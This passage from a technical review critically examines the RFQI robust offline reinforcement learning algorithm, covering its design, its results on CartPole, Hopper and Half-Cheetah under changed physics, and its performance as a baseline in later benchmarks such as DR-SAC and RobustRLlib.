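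The algorithm uses gradient descent on small batches instead of exact ERM. In each of 500,000 iterations, it draws 1,000 records, fits the dual network to them, and then uses the same records to update the value networks. For Hopper, the dual network has about 5,200 parameters, enough to fit the individual values V(s') in a batch quite closely. In a noisy environment, this could bring back the overestimate that a limited class G is supposed to prevent.

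Since the actions are continuous, the algorithm can't compute V(s') by comparing them all. Instead, a generative model trained on the dataset proposes actions, another network adjusts them slightly, and the algorithm uses the highest value among them. This keeps the policy close to the data, whereas the theorem relies on its coverage assumption. To value each action, the algorithm gives 75% weight to the lower of the two value networks' estimates and 25% to the higher, which adds caution unrelated to ρ.

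The records come from continuous runs of a trained policy, so they are not independent. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, also lacks the fail state that the theory assumes. An episode continues even if the robot falls on its back, and rewards can be negative.

### Results on CartPole, Hopper and Half-Cheetah

The CartPole dataset has 100,000 records from a trained policy that took random actions 30% of the time. The two Hopper datasets and the Half-Cheetah dataset have a million records each. One Hopper dataset comes from a similar mixture of trained and random actions. The other Hopper dataset and the Half-Cheetah dataset come from partly trained policies, and are standard "medium" datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection for offline learning.

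Panaganti and colleagues trained RFQI and ordinary fitted Q-iteration (FQI) on the same data with the same architecture, then tested both under changed physics. This isolates the effect of the dual step better than a comparison with an unrelated algorithm would.

| Test | RFQI | FQI |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | about 3,200 | about 1,400 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | about 3,000 | about 1,400 |
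| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | about 5,500 | about 4,300 |

On CartPole, when 40% of actions were random, RFQI's return was 75% higher than FQI's. It was similar to the return of a soft-robust version of DQN, which trains online on several models, whereas RFQI used offline data from only one.

On the D4RL data, however, the two methods performed about equally in Hopper when the actuator range or thigh joint stiffness changed, and in Half-Cheetah when joint damping or friction changed. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that the data may not have been informative about those parameters. TD3, a standard online algorithm, also did well in Hopper as long as the changes were small.

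A grid search from 0.2 to 0.6 set RFQI's radius ρ to 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for Half-Cheetah. If the search used the changed environments, RFQI was tried with five radii on each test, while FQI, which has no radius, was tried once. The main text reports averages over 20 seeded runs, but the appendix captions describe averages over 20 episodes. Twenty episodes from a single trained agent would not show how much the result varies between training runs.

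### Is the dual function responsible?

Hopper and Half-Cheetah are deterministic simulators like CartPole, so RFQI's exact update differs from the ordinary one only in its discount factor, which is γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ. With the reported γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, the factor in Hopper is 0.495, so a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of less than 0.001. In Half-Cheetah, with ρ = 0.3, the factor is 0.693.

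The policy hops well despite its short horizon, possibly because the restriction to actions similar to the recorded ones keeps it close to a policy that already works. A low discount factor may also help offline learning by reducing the influence of poorly fitted future values. Panaganti and colleagues don't test ordinary FQI with a discount factor of 0.495, which would be the natural comparison because it has the same exact update and needs no dual network. Their tests therefore show that the complete algorithm can be more robust than FQI at γ = 0.99, but not that learning a dual function was necessary.

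Ghosh and colleagues compared their online dual-network agent with OPROVI-TV, which solves the total variation update exactly in a table. On CartPole with ρ = 0.4 and 0.6, the network matched the tabular solver in every type of test and often earned higher returns. Since an approximation can't beat an exact solution on the objective they share, the higher returns must arise either because the tested changes differ from the worst case or because the solver loses detail when it divides CartPole's continuous states into a table.

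### RFQI as a baseline in later work

Cui and colleagues ran RFQI on five tasks with a million records each. On Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, both RFQI and FQI performed so poorly in the unchanged environment that the researchers left RFQI out of the robustness comparison. They suggest that BCQ, which keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, was a poor match for their data because 30% to 50% of the actions were random.

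In CartPole, every method first reached the maximum return of 500. DR-SAC did better than RFQI when some actions were random, especially when fewer than half were. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land softly, DR-SAC had a return of 240 when engine power changed by 20%, while all the other methods fell below 180. With wind, RFQI did worse than FQI.

These comparisons put RFQI at a disadvantage. DR-SAC used a KL radius tuned for each task, and RFQI used the same number as its total variation radius, although the two scales are unrelated. In CartPole this number was 0.75, which is above the range Panaganti and colleagues searched and lowers the effective discount factor to about 0.25.

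In Pendulum and Reacher, rewards are never positive, so a state worth zero is the best possible outcome instead of the worst. If V(s') = −10 and ρ = 0.2, RFQI's formula gives −8 when the dual variable can be negative and −10 when it can't, and neither value is a worst case. Adding a constant to the rewards would avoid the problem.

DR-SAC's results are also hard to attribute to its uncertainty set. In a deterministic simulator, an exact KL set contains only the nominal model. Pendulum, Reacher and Half-Cheetah are deterministic, so any robustness from the KL update there must come from the spread of the VAE's generated next states, which reflects the VAE's errors.

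The timing results are easier to interpret.

| Task | FQI | RFQI | SAC | DR-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 min | 93 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| LunarLander | 17 min | 238 min | 16 min | 36 min |
| Reacher | 14 min | 159 min | 13 min | 32 min |

DR-SAC is a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC). Adding robustness multiplied training time by 11 to 14 for RFQI, but by at most 2.5 for DR-SAC. RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps for each dual fit, compared with five for DR-SAC. With 5, 10 or 100 steps, RFQI trained faster on LunarLander, but its return fell even when the environment was unchanged. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of base algorithm, KL distance and generative model, so the test doesn't show that the total variation loss is the cause.

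The broadest comparison so far, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 changes to the environment, half for online methods and half for offline ones, with five training runs per method. Scores are on a scale where 0 is usually a random policy and 100 an expert or other reference policy. On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the smallest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest.

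RFQI is one of three offline methods that change the learning rule. The other two are RORL, which smooths values and policies around recorded states, and ATLA-IQL, which trains against an adversary that distorts observations. This group scored 2.9 points above the average of the standard methods, the smallest lead of any group. Offline methods that use a learned model to generate future states scored 9.8 points above that average.

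The published averages also allow a rough estimate for RFQI. The three generative methods all build on IQL and beat it by 2.5 points on average, so IQL was about 7.3 points above the average of the standard methods. ATLA-IQL beat IQL by 3.8 points, so it was about 11.1 above that average. For the group of three to average 2.9, RFQI and RORL must together average about 1.2 points below the standard methods, assuming every method counts equally. Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest robust offline method. If that also holds on this set of tests, RFQI was more than 13 points below the standard average, even though they let it keep its best checkpoint from training while the other methods used their last.
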